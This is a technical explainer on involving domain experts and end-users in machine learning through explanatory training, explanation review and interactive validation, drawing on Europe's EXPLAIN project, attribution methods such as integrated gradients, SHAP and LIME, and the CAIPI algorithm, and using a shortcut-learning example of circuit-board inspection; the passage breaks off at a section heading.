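# Explanatory Training, Explanation Review and Interactive Validation: Involving Domain Experts and End-Users in a Machine Learning Lifecycle

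## The three stages and who takes part in them

Explanatory training, explanation review and interactive validation are three stages in a machine learning model's life when people outside the machine learning team look at how the model reaches its outputs and correct what is wrong. Explanatory training happens while engineers are building the model, explanation review just before they release it, and interactive validation once it is in daily use. The scheme grew out of European industry, where the people who know a process well (how a pulp digester behaves, what a bad solder joint looks like) can rarely program a model of it. It addresses the problem of models that give right answers for bad reasons, which ordinary testing tends to miss.

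### How a model passes its test for the wrong reason

In supervised learning, engineers collect example inputs and pair each with the correct output, called the label. For a model that inspects circuit boards, the inputs are photographs and the labels are "defective" or "good". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training program runs the examples through it, measures how far its outputs are from the labels (the loss), changes the numbers slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. This procedure doesn't specify which part of a photograph the model should use, so the model can come to rely on any cue that reduces the loss.

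A model might memorise its training examples, so engineers keep some examples out of training. They run the trained model on these held-out data and count how often it is right. The score estimates how well the model will do on new examples, provided they come from the same source. If the score is good enough, they deploy the model, which means installing it where it receives live data and a person or machine acts on its outputs.

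That proviso is essential. Suppose a factory has 1,000 images of circuit boards, 500 of which show defects. A repair worker usually sticks a paper tag on boards that look bad before anyone photographs them, so the tag appears on 475 of the defective boards (95%) and 25 of the good ones (5%). A model that has learned only the rule "tag means defect" correctly classifies the 475 tagged defective boards and the 475 untagged good ones, or 950 out of 1,000 (95%).

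The engineers then test the model on 200 images held out at random. The worker's habit affects these images too, so about 95 of the 100 defective boards carry a tag, as do about 5 of the 100 good ones, and the model again scores about 95%. A bigger held-out set would only make the engineers surer of that score. They would even ship this model, which reads tags, over one that examined the solder joints and scored 93%.

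The company then installs the model on another production line, where tags appear on boards at random. Let *d* be the share of boards with defects and *t* the share with tags. The rule is right about tagged boards with defects and untagged boards without them, so its accuracy is *d* × *t* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *t*). If half the boards are defective, the accuracy is 50% for any value of *t*, the same as guessing at random.

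The tag is a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no proper connection with the task, so a model that relies on it fails elsewhere. The original data included 50 boards that break the pattern, and the rule gets all of them wrong. Scoring those boards separately would have revealed the problem, but someone would have to suspect the tag first to separate them, because the labels record only defects.

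An explanation can also reveal the problem. One common kind, an attribution, scores how much each part of an input influenced one output. For a photograph, the scores are shown as a heatmap. If the heatmap is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes, it highlights the tag and not the solder joints. An inspector with no training in machine learning can then see that something is wrong.

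### The people and their tasks

That inspector is a domain expert, someone who knows the process being modelled but need not know machine learning. An end-user is a person who acts on the model's outputs in daily work. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a pulp mill, where sensors on large rotating machines collect vibration data. The domain experts are vibration analysts, who look at which measurements most influenced a prediction and tell the machine learning engineers if one had too much influence or none. The end-users are the mill's operators, who receive recommended actions from the finished system and accept or reject them. They mostly want to know why the system recommended this action and not the one they had in mind.

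Whether someone is a domain expert or an end-user depends more on the task than on the person. The EXPLAIN project's 2025 guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, lists the vibration analyst, who watches for anomalies and has to set sensible alarm levels, among the users of the finished system. A company using the scheme therefore has to decide who will take each role for each model. Machine learning engineers take part in all three stages, since neither experts nor end-users retrain the models themselves.

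In explanatory training, experts see a model's outputs with explanations and correct both, and the engineers train the model on the corrections. In explanation review, before release, domain experts examine the trained model's reasoning for wrong concepts and learned biases. In interactive validation, after deployment, end-users see outputs with explanations, judge them and send feedback. This feedback can start another round of training on the deployed model, called incremental explanatory training.

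| Stage | Who takes part | What they see | What they can change | What the stage checks for | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory training | Domain experts, working with machine learning engineers | Outputs on training examples, each with an explanation | Labels, explanations and the choice of training examples | Wrong cues, while the model is still taking shape | A corrected model, ready for testing |
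| Explanation review | Domain experts, with engineers supplying the explanations | The reasoning of the trained model across many examples | Whether the model goes forward or back to training | Wrong concepts, and biases that came in with the data | A model fit for release, or a list of faults |
| Interactive validation | End-users | Live outputs with explanations, usually on a dashboard | Their own response to each output, and the feedback they send | Errors in operation, including those that arise after release | Recorded judgements, as material for further training |

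In the factory with the tags, an expert in the first stage could mark the tag as irrelevant, and the engineers could train the model to ignore it. If nobody noticed the problem then, the experts could still catch it in the second stage, before release. After release, only the end-users could catch it, and by then the model would be passing bad boards.

Explanations have not usually been made for any of these people. Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, interviewed people in a range of industrial roles and sectors and concluded that most explanation methods centre on model evaluation and on data scientists. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of systems that involve factory workers, describes much the same gap. In one of its examples, a system estimates how tired workers are, and the explanation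 lists the angular velocity at a chest sensor and the maximum heart rate as the strongest predictors. This is informative to an analyst, but the dashboard cannot turn it into an instruction that a worker or a scheduler could follow. An explanation that lets an engineer find a fault may be of no use to an operator in the middle of a shift, so the three stages cannot simply share one display.

### The EXPLAIN project

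The scheme comes from EXPLAIN, short for "EXPLanatory interactive Artificial intelligence for INdustry", which ran from May 2022 to the spring of 2025 under ITEA, a European programme for joint research on software. ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries* lists fifteen partners. The German partners were ABB's research centre, which led the project, the consultancy Eraneos, the power company LEAG, the Technical University of Darmstadt and the University of Hildesheim. The Dutch partners were Delft University of Technology and the companies Mek, Prodrive and Signify. The Swedish partners were a second ABB research unit, the mining company Boliden, the forestry group Södra, the vibration specialists Viking Analytics, and the universities of Linköping and Umeå. The guidebook describes the project as EU-funded, though the funders it names are national. Vinnova's *EUREKA ITEA4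 EXPLAIN* lists the Swedish agency's contribution as 16.7 million kronor.

Eight industrial use cases shaped the work. They included forecasting next-day electricity prices and detecting anomalies at LEAG's Boxberg power station, froth flotation at Boliden (which uses bubbles to separate minerals from crushed ore), the digester of a pulp mill, vibration monitoring, visual inspection of circuit boards, and maintenance planning for rolling mills.

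In 2023, the German partners in the EXPLAIN project dropped their plan to model the operation of rolling mills, according to the *Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, their final report to their funder. The defect records were in a proprietary inspection system whose format they could not work with satisfactorily, and they had no labelled images. They moved to maintenance planning instead. The whole scheme depends on usable data, because experts can only correct a model once it exists.

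The partners thought the stages were necessary mainly because people in industry did not trust AI and so did not use it. ITEA's *An explainable, interactive approach to machine learning*, a profile written while the project was under way, attributes low adoption to models "without clear or transparent inner reasoning and outputs". It also predicts, without citing a source, that only 15% of AI projects started in 2022 would succeed. The practitioners among Faubel and colleagues had seen many pilots but few models in continuous use, and they report that staff bypass deployed models that are less accurate, and especially less explainable, than they expect. These reports are useful because they come from people with long experience of plants, but no measurements support them.

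The project also aimed to stop machine learning developers and software developers from working separately, and to retain the knowledge of experienced operators after they retire. The guidebook adds a legal reason, since Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and open to human oversight. From the start, the partners also wanted experts to uncover misleading biases in the training data, which is the aim relevant to shortcuts.

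The aims of winning trust and finding faults can conflict. An inspector who sees a heatmap highlighting a paper tag should trust the model less, but a company that judged explanations only by how readily staff accepted the system would count that inspector as a failure. The guidebook describes explainability as a "trust calibration tool", which allows trust to fall as well as rise, but much of the project's publicity is about acceptance. The useful measure for catching shortcuts is whether people reject the models they should reject.

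### Twelve steps from requirements to update

Faubel and colleagues place the stages within a cycle of twelve steps, five in development (D1 to D5) and seven in production (P1 to P7). The cycle is part of an architecture for MLOps, the practices and software companies use to train, version, deploy, monitor and update models.

Development begins with requirement identification (D1), in which people who know the process help define what the model has to do. The next step is data collection (D2), for which the authors want a system that records which sensor or camera produced each sample, when, and preferably with what settings. They also want people to be able to mark a sample as bad so that no later step uses it. In the factory with the tags, these records might already show that most tagged boards came past the same bench.

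The third step, explanatory modeling (D3), is the explanatory training stage. Experts can add labels, remove harmful samples, increase the weight of helpful ones or clean the data. They also receive the model's outputs with explanations, and the engineers use the experts' feedback to improve the training set or adjust the loss function. Both ways of using feedback come from explanatory interactive learning (XIL), a family of methods in which a model explains its predictions and a person corrects the explanations as well as the labels.

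The next two checks are easy to confuse. Statistical validation (D4) tests the model on held-out data. The usual measures for a classifier include precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of defects that the model finds), and the tag rule scores 95% on both. Explanation-based review (D5) is the explanation review stage, where domain experts examine the reasoning behind those results. A model can pass either check and fail the other. One that looks only at solder joints but finds just 60% of the defects is useless even though its reasoning is sound. The tag rule should never be deployed, despite its high scores, because it relies on the tag.

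The paper's requirements reflect this separation too. Faubel and colleagues sort their requirements for explanations into five groups, which cover, for example, which explanation methods the system must support and how it tracks them. They assign each group to steps of the cycle. All five apply at D5 and none at D4. The requirements for human feedback don't apply at D4 either. The held-out test therefore remains a calculation that needs no expert, and the review is an additional check with its own tools.

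Production starts with deployment (P1). The system loads live data (P2), prepares them (P3), and shows the end-user an explanation along with each output (P4). It then records the output and the responses of the user and the system (P5). Steps P4 and P5 make up interactive validation. Incremental explanatory training (P6) uses the collected data to improve the model, and the improved model replaces the old one (P7).

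The list has no second statistical validation or explanation review between P6 and P7. The authors ask for some monitoring of the explanations at P6, such as checking whether they stay stable when the input changes slightly. But a company that followed the twelve steps exactly could still check its first model thoroughly and then replace it with one that no domain expert had examined. Feedback from a control room can also contain shortcuts, so it seems wise to send every updated model back through D4 and D5.

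The production half of the cycle exists largely because of drift, a change after training in the input data (data drift) or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs (concept drift). In the plant examples given by Faubel and colleagues, data drift can occur when a new supplier delivers raw material of a different quality or a sensor slowly loses its calibration. A fouled heat exchanger or worn pump can cause concept drift, because the same readings then require a different output.

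Drift and shortcuts are separate problems, though drift often exposes a shortcut. Drift can spoil a model that was sound at release, while a shortcut is there from the start and does no visible harm until conditions change. Software can detect many kinds of drift with statistical tests and no human help, but the tag example shows how a simple test may miss the change that matters. In the original 1,000 images, exactly half the boards carry a tag. If half the boards on the new line also carry one, at random, a monitor that tracks how often tags appear will register no change, while accuracy falls from 95% to 50%. An operator would notice the problem sooner, because good boards would keep appearing on the reject pile.

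In 2023 the full cycle was still a plan. Faubel and colleagues describe the feedback component of their general implementation as a prototype in which users could not yet comment on explanations, and the electronics partners' system lacked automated retraining. By 2025, according to the EXPLAIN project's guidebook, several companies had implemented the architecture. ITEA's *EXPLAIN brings explainable, trustworthy and human-centred AI to industry* (2025) reports that Viking Analytics had launched a vibration monitoring product and that Prodrive was using an inspection tool internally. ITEA does not report whether either system went through all three stages.

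The sources use different names for the stages. ITEA's *EXPLAIN*, the original project description, lists four new steps: explanatory training, explanation review, the explanation of every output to end-users, and feedback from end-users that can trigger incremental explanatory training. Faubel and colleagues also list four, but call them "explanatory modeling", "explanation-based review", "output explanations" and "incremental explanatory training". The guidebook uses the original names for the first two and merges the others into one phase, "Interactive Validation and Feedback". The versions differ little in substance. However, the guidebook says that in explanatory training the model will correct itself "in real time", which is hard to reconcile with its own warning that retraining a complex model can take hours or days.

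### Two neighbouring practices

Explanatory training resembles active learning, in which the system chooses the examples that people label, so that they spend their time where a label should improve the model most. The two combine well, and Faubel and colleagues, who also make this comparison, require an interface that guides people to the difficult samples first. In active learning, however, people provide only labels, and in the factory every label was already correct. Choosing the images on which the model is least certain, as active learning usually does, may not help either, because a model that relies on tags can be confident but wrong about the 50 boards that break the pattern. In explanatory training, an expert can mark the tag as irrelevant, which gives the model information that a label on a single board doesn't contain.

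The other closely related practice is human approval of single decisions, in which an operator accepts or rejects a recommendation and the plant acts accordingly. This can prevent a particular mistake, which may matter most in a power station. But the model doesn't change, so it will make the same recommendation again for the same bad reason, perhaps to an operator who is less likely to reject it. Interactive validation also lets the operator reject a recommendation, but it records the rejection and the explanation the operator saw, which the engineers can use to change the model.

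## Choosing explanations that experts can correct

Experts and end-users can only correct a model through an explanation they understand. Before the first session, engineers have to find out what each person needs to know and choose explanation methods that reliably provide that information. If they choose badly, an expert may correct a misleading heatmap and introduce errors into a sound model.

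### Finding out what people need to know

The EXPLAIN project's guidebook starts with interviews about the process, what can go wrong, the operators' goals and education, whether the present systems are always correct, and how operators feel about giving feedback. The interview protocol hardly mentions explanations, which is sensible because operators who have never worked with a machine learning model would struggle to say what they want explained.

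Task analysis then links each stage of the process to the operator's goals and the information needed there. A change to a pulp digester takes several hours to show its effect, so operators would find a forecast hard to judge without the recent adjustments beside it. Work domain analysis instead describes the plant, including the purposes it must serve, the functions that achieve them and the equipment behind each function. This can reveal needs that no operator mentions in an interview.

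The project rewrote the resulting requirements as questions a user might ask. The idea came from *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), which argues that the right explanation depends on the question. For example, "Where is the anomaly coming from?" needs a different display from "Has it happened before?" The paper's question bank is a useful start, but it is based on 20 interviews with design practitioners at IBM, as *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) points out, not on interviews with users.

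*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) adds two follow-up prompts: why would you ask this, and what would a good answer look like? Its researchers tried them on nine doctors and research nurses. Engineers can test a prototype against the answers to the second prompt. Some questions can be answered without an explanation method. For example, inspection operators in EXPLAIN wanted to know who had labelled the training images and when the model was last updated, which a plain record can show.

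Experts' time is scarce, and the guidebook warns that operators tend to drift into discussing the process. Mock-ups help because they are easy to change. The German partners planned to show them to users before programming anything, according to the EXPLAIN project's final report. It is less clear how well these methods work together. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), which reports early findings from Daimler Truck, found no earlier study that had followed explainability requirements from first interview to validation in a real company.

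### How attributions are computed

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one input changes very slightly. It fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* receives an attribution of zero even though the output depends only on *x*.

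Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input *x′*, which stands for the absence of any signal, to the actual input *x*. For a model *F*, the attribution to feature *i* is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

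SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The calculation switches features from their baseline to their actual values one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has too many orders to try, so software approximates the average.

The two methods can disagree even when both are computed exactly. Suppose a production line's output is limited by the slower of two pumps, so that *F* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂). The baseline is both pumps off, and the actual input is *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3. All along the straight line the first pump is the slower one, so its gradient is 1 and the second pump's is 0:

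- Integrated gradients give the first pump (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 and the second (3 − 0) × 0 = 0.
- Shapley values give each pump ½. In either order, the first switch changes nothing, because the other pump is still off, and the second switch adds the full 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues use this function and call the choice between the answers somewhat subjective. An engineer looking for the bottleneck wants the first answer. But an expert who saw a zero beside the second pump might wrongly report that the model ignores that pump.

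The mathematics doesn't settle which explanation to choose, because it doesn't show an engineer which question the expert is asking. The 2017 paper argued that certain axioms uniquely justified integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples, and they prove uniqueness under four other sets of axioms.

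The choice of baseline also affects the attributions, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) makes the attribution zero for any pixel equal to the baseline. With the usual black baseline, a pure black scorch mark on a circuit board gets no attribution even if the model depends on it entirely.

LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by blanking out patches of a photograph, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights are the attribution. This works on any model and on tables as well as images, but Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, warn that random sampling can make the attribution imprecise.

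With any of these methods, the expert can mark an input as irrelevant or as wrongly neglected, and engineers can train the model on that correction. But the expert can't see which property of the input mattered. Teso and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that highlights a red sports car, which doesn't show whether the model responded to a car, a sports car or the colour red.

### Other explanations and the corrections they allow

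A reference case is a past example shown beside the current one. Engineers can choose it by its similarity to the current input or by its influence on the output. The direct way to measure influence is to delete a training example, retrain the model and see what changes. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, though noise and model complexity can make the estimates unreliable. Only a case chosen by influence explains the model, because the model may never have used a case that is merely similar. A similar case may still help an operator decide what to do. If an influential example is mislabeled, the expert can correct the label.

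A counterfactual is the smallest change to an input that would change the model's output, and a program finds it by searching for the nearest input *x′* that gets the other answer. If removing a board's paper tag is the smallest change that switches the output from "defective" to "good", the inspector has good evidence that the model is using the tag as a shortcut, because the output did change. The search can also produce impossible inputs, such as one where a pressure drops while everything connected to it stays the same. An expert can reject these, which gives the engineers a constraint they didn't have.

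Concept-based models make a decision in two steps. The first module, usually opaque, turns the raw input into scores for named properties such as "solder bridge" or "missing component". The second module is transparent and combines the scores, most often as a weighted sum. The expert can correct a score or object to a weight. This removes much of the ambiguity in the sports-car example, but someone has to define the properties first, and a shortcut can still distort the scores.

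An uncertainty band is a range around a forecast. Engineers can compute it by training the model to predict two limits, such as the prices that tomorrow's price should fall below 5% and 95% of the time. About 90% of actual prices should then fall inside the band, which engineers can check by counting. The band doesn't show why the model made a forecast, so an expert can't use it to correct the model's reasoning. But the expert can point out, for example, that the band is too narrow on public holidays, and the engineers can look for more data on those days.

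The last column of this table follows the mappings and dashboards in the guidebook, except in the entry for concepts. Concepts suit images because an inspector can't interpret a single pixel on its own.

| Explanation | Question it answers | What the expert can correct | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Which inputs mattered most? | An input the model should ignore or use more | Images (heatmaps), anomalies (sensors or frequencies), forecasts (features over time) |
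| Reference case | Has this happened before? What does a good part look like? | The label of a past example, or its place in the data | All three |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed the output? | A change that should not matter or could not happen | Anomalies; forecasts when there is time to explore |
| Concept-based | Which named properties did the model find? | A property's score or weight | Images |
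| Uncertainty band | How sure is the model? | Nothing directly; shows where data are thin | Forecasts; also anomalies, and images as a confidence score |

Users in EXPLAIN liked combinations of explanations. For circuit boards, they valued a heatmap of the defect next to a picture of a compliant component. Power plant operators rated feature importance as the most helpful part of the anomaly dashboard because it could guide a colleague in the field to the fault. They also liked the counterfactual, which showed how a signal should have looked, because their current systems don't offer that comparison. Forecasts were harder to explain. Some operators understood uncertainty bands better than others, and past trends drawn over current data could confuse them.

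These ratings are about usefulness. An operator cannot tell from a dashboard whether the highlighted sensor is the one the model relied on.

### Tests before an expert sees anything

Engineers should therefore test an explanation method before showing it to experts. The German partners' plan called for early computational tests of stability, consistency, fidelity and running time. Faubel and colleagues also list completeness and relevance among the properties a system should track.

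The most important property is faithfulness, which engineers usually test by removing inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions of this test. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when engineers remove the top-rated features, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when they keep only those features, and it should be small. For example, if a model gives a tagged board a defect score of 0.95 and covering the tag cuts the score to 0.10, a heatmap that highlights the tag has a comprehensiveness of 0.85. If covering the solder joints only cuts the score to 0.94, a heatmap that highlights them has a comprehensiveness of 0.01.

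Choosing what to put in the gap is difficult. A grey square on a circuit board is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop just because the image is unfamiliar. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on the replacement. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines a faithful attribution as one that predicts what happens when someone alters the input, provided the altered inputs are of a kind the model was trained on. Engineers could fill the gap with bare board from another photograph, or include covered patches in the training images.

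Even then, one score is not enough, because accepted criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds. A company should choose the criterion closest to the correction it will ask experts to make. For example, if experts will mark regions as irrelevant, the company should use a test that removes those regions.

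The other properties are easier to measure but also easier to misread:

- **Stability** is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An expert can't correct a heatmap that jumps around between near-identical photographs. But a method that always drew the same picture would be perfectly stable, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) cautions that common measures can penalise legitimate changes.
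- **Completeness** usually means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline. Integrated gradients satisfy this by construction, so a pass shows that the software works and little else. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the check for that purpose, with more steps if the sum is off.
- **Relevance** is the absence of unneeded information. Hiding low scores makes a display readable, though the cut-off should not hide a weak cue that recurs in every image.
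- **Running time** depends on how often the method must run the model. Integrated gradients usually need 20 to 300 runs, while a single Shapley ordering of 10,000 pixels needs 10,000. At a hundredth of a second per run, that is at most 3 seconds against 100. A review can wait overnight for its heatmaps, but an inspector on the line cannot.

### What heatmaps show about a model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the heatmaps. In another, they trained a network until it had memorised shuffled labels, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method helps people debug a model, its heatmaps should change greatly in both tests.

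Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, passed. Guided backpropagation and a GradCAM variant built on it failed because their heatmaps barely changed as the weights were randomized. Integrated gradients had mixed results. The signs of its scores became unrelated to the originals almost at once, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the heatmap after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using a model. They concluded that judging heatmaps by eye is unsafe.

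An experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), reported in *Feature salience*, is closer to the factory with the tags. They trained networks on three versions of a dataset with 4,800 photographs each of cats and dogs. In the first version, a translucent watermark covered part of the picture in 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so the networks could use it as a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of the images of each animal, and in the third on none. The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance of scoring a random dog image above a random cat image, was 0.92 on similar data and 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

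The researchers then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based form of SHAP. All five highlighted the watermark in all three groups, even in networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to its area, while whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training explained at most 3%.

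This is a serious problem for the whole scheme, because an inspector who sees a heatmap highlight a paper tag might see much the same heatmap from a model that never learned to use tags. The study doesn't show that every method has this problem, since it did not include LIME or GradCAM, and it used absolute values, which discard the signs that Adebayo and colleagues found more responsive. But a highlighted tag should be treated as a reason to investigate, not as a finding. A simple way to investigate is to edit the tag out of some photographs, run them through the model again and see whether the outputs change.

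The signs of attributions may not be reliable either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. In a linear model, SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at about 0.26 with how much each feature mattered, and at about −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, with the direction of its effect. Language-model features are very different from sensor readings, but asking an expert to correct an attribution's sign would be rash without first testing whether the sign is reliable.

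No explanation method is best overall in recent comparisons. In the image tests of *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME scored 0.926 on a localisation measure, against 0.635 for integrated gradients and 0.556 for plain gradients. On a test that alters the top-rated pixels, where lower scores are better, LIME did no better than plain gradients (6.37 against 6.33). LIME was good at finding the object, but the model may have relied on other parts of the image. Shortcuts often lie outside the object, so localisation scores are of little use to a company looking for shortcuts.

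*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) shows two common attribution methods producing different heatmaps for the same time series recording. *NVExplain* (2026) compares methods for explaining forecasts. On one dataset, integrated gradients had the highest faithfulness pass rate, 76.1%, against 67.1% for the paper's own method, which needs much less computation. On weather data, a SHAP variant for time series gave a fragmented map that was hard to read. A smooth map is easier for an operator to read, but smoothness is not evidence that the map is correct.

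The safest way to choose an explanation method is to test the candidates on the company's own data with a planted fault. Engineers can train one model on images where a harmless sticker predicts defects and another on images where it appears at random. If they can't tell the two models apart from a method's heatmaps, experts shouldn't be given that method to detect shortcuts.

### Correlations and causes

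Even a faithful attribution can mislead, because it describes the model but people tend to read it as a description of the plant. EXPLAIN encountered this problem with operators of continuous processes. According to the guidebook, feature importance often reflects correlations, while operators think about which parameters cause others to change.

Suppose operators open a cooling valve whenever a reactor starts to overheat. The records will then show high temperatures when the valve is open, and a model may learn to forecast a higher temperature from an open valve. An explanation that attributes the forecast to the valve describes the model correctly, but an operator will call it absurd because opening the valve actually cools the reactor. The forecast works as long as operators keep using the valve the same way, but it would be dangerous as advice on whether to open it. Whether the expert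 should correct the model therefore depends on what the company will use it for.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) warns of the same confusion in shops, where a high score for a promotion means that the model relied on the promotion, not that the promotion caused the sales. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites psychological work that treats causal reasoning as central to how people understand things, so they are likely to infer a cause even when the display doesn't give one. A careful label on the display will therefore only partly prevent the confusion.

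Some inputs look irrelevant to an expert but are still worth keeping. For example, a bearing's temperature might equal the outside temperature, plus 20 degrees if the bearing is faulty. The outside temperature is unrelated to faults, but a good model subtracts it from the bearing's temperature and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 10 degrees. The outside temperature therefore rightly receives a high attribution score. If an expert marks it as irrelevant and the engineers remove it, the model can no longer distinguish a healthy bearing on a 25-degree day from a faulty one on a 5-degree day, because both bearings are at 25 degrees. Statisticians call such inputs suppressors, and Clark and colleagues stress that optimal models have to use them.

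So experts should be asked whether a highlighted input would still predict the outcome on another line, with another supplier or under a different operating practice, not whether it causes the outcome. The outside temperature passes this test, but the paper tag doesn't. The valve passes for forecasting only while the operating practice stays the same.

Engineers could also build a causal model, which represents causes and effects and can predict the effect of an action. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) favours this approach because maintenance planners have to compare the consequences of different actions. However, a causal model requires reliable knowledge of the causal links, which may not exist for a whole plant. Counterfactuals from an ordinary model can't replace a causal model because they show how the ordinary model's output would change, which may differ from how the plant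 would respond.

### Models that are transparent from the start

Many of these problems come from explaining an opaque model after the fact. A short decision tree, a set of rules or a regression with few terms needs no separate explanation that could misrepresent it. Experts can also correct such models directly. Given the rule "reject if the tag is present or the joint is cracked", an expert can delete the first condition, and everyone can see which boards that affects. *Rethinking industrial artificial intelligence* (2025) recommends these models for industry because their explanations are clear and consistent.

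Teso and colleagues note that transparent models work poorly on raw data such as images, where no single input has a meaning. Trees and rule lists quickly become unreadable as they grow, and edits by different experts can conflict. A transparent model also learns correlations like any other model, so the cooling valve would appear with the same puzzling sign.

EXPLAIN concentrated on explanations added after a model is built. For electricity prices, the German project plan described decision trees and linear regression as less suitable than neural networks and large ensembles of trees, because so many factors affect the price. This judgement may well be right, but it was made in advance. The guidebook also advises companies to consider explainability after they have achieved solid performance. By then they have largely chosen a model and may never have tried a transparent one.

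For tables of named measurements, it makes more sense to train a transparent model alongside the opaque one and compare them on data from another line or season, because a gap in accuracy on the original data may come partly from a shortcut the opaque model found. If the transparent model is nearly as good, experts can correct it without relying on any attribution method. For photographs and raw vibration signals, a transparent model is often not an option, and experts will need heatmaps backed by tests in which engineers change the input and observe the output.

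## Running an explanatory training session

Once an explanation method passes its tests, engineers can start a session with an expert. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) divides such a session into four repeating steps: select, explain, obtain and revise. The program selects an example, explains the model's output on it and obtains corrections from the expert. The engineers then revise the model.

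Engineers can pick examples by hand, at random or by a rule, such as choosing those the model is least certain about. The explanation is usually a heatmap, and the method used to produce it limits which models engineers can use. GradCAM, for example, works only with convolutional networks, a common type of image model. The expert can mark regions the model should ignore, regions it should use, or both. Regions to ignore are usually easier to mark. An inspector sees at once that a paper tag is irrelevant but may need several minutes to outline every solder joint that matters. However, Friedrich and colleagues warn that a model that stops using one wrong cue may switch to another. To revise the model, engineers can penalise it for relying on regions it should ignore or give it new training examples.

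### The CAIPI algorithm

CAIPI, the first XIL method, relies on new training examples. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, introduced it together with the idea of XIL itself. The algorithm starts with a small set *L* of labelled examples, a large pool *U* of unlabelled ones and a limit *T* on the number of rounds. It has thirteen lines:

1. Fit a model *f* to *L*.
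2. Begin a round.
3. Select an example *x* from *U* that should be informative for the current model.
4. Compute the model's prediction *ŷ* for *x*.
5. Compute an explanation *ẑ* of that prediction.
6. Show *x*, *ŷ* and *ẑ* to the expert.
7. Obtain the correct label *y* and, if needed, a correction *C*. This is the set of components (patches of an image or words of a text) that the explanation presents as relevant and the expert considers irrelevant.
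8. Turn *C* into counterexamples, which are altered copies of *x* with labels.
9. Add *x* with its label, and all the counterexamples, to *L*.
10. Remove *x* from *U*, along with any counterexample that happens to be there.
11. Fit *f* again, to the enlarged *L*.
12. Repeat from line 3 until *T* rounds have passed or *f* is good enough.
13. Return *f*.

Line 5 works with any explanation method that scores components. Teso and Kersting used LIME. Because LIME samples randomly, they ran it ten times and kept the components it picked most often. Line 11 can be slow, so a company would probably collect a batch of corrections before each refit.

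In line 7, the expert responds to one of three outcomes. If the model is right for the right reasons, there is nothing to correct. If the prediction is wrong, the expert gives the correct label but doesn't have to correct the explanation. If the model is right for the wrong reasons, the expert marks the irrelevant components. Ordinary active learning collects only labels, so it has no equivalent of this last outcome.

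To make a counterexample, the program copies *x*, replaces a marked component and keeps the label. It makes *c* copies for each marked component, so an expert who marks three patches when *c* is 5 adds 15 examples. The replacement can be random, a chosen alternative or the same component from another training example of the same class. The last option would be a mistake in the factory with the tags, because 95% of the defective boards carry a tag and a patch taken from another defective board would usually put one back.

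A simple linear model shows why counterexamples work. Suppose it scores each board as *w*₁ × crack + *w*₂ × tag + *b*, where crack and tag are 1 if present and 0 if not. If two copies of a board differ only in the tag, their scores differ by *w*₂. Giving both the same score would require *w*₂ to be zero, but training only requires them to get the same label, so counterexamples push *w*₂ towards zero without forcing it all the way.

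### Forty corrected circuit boards

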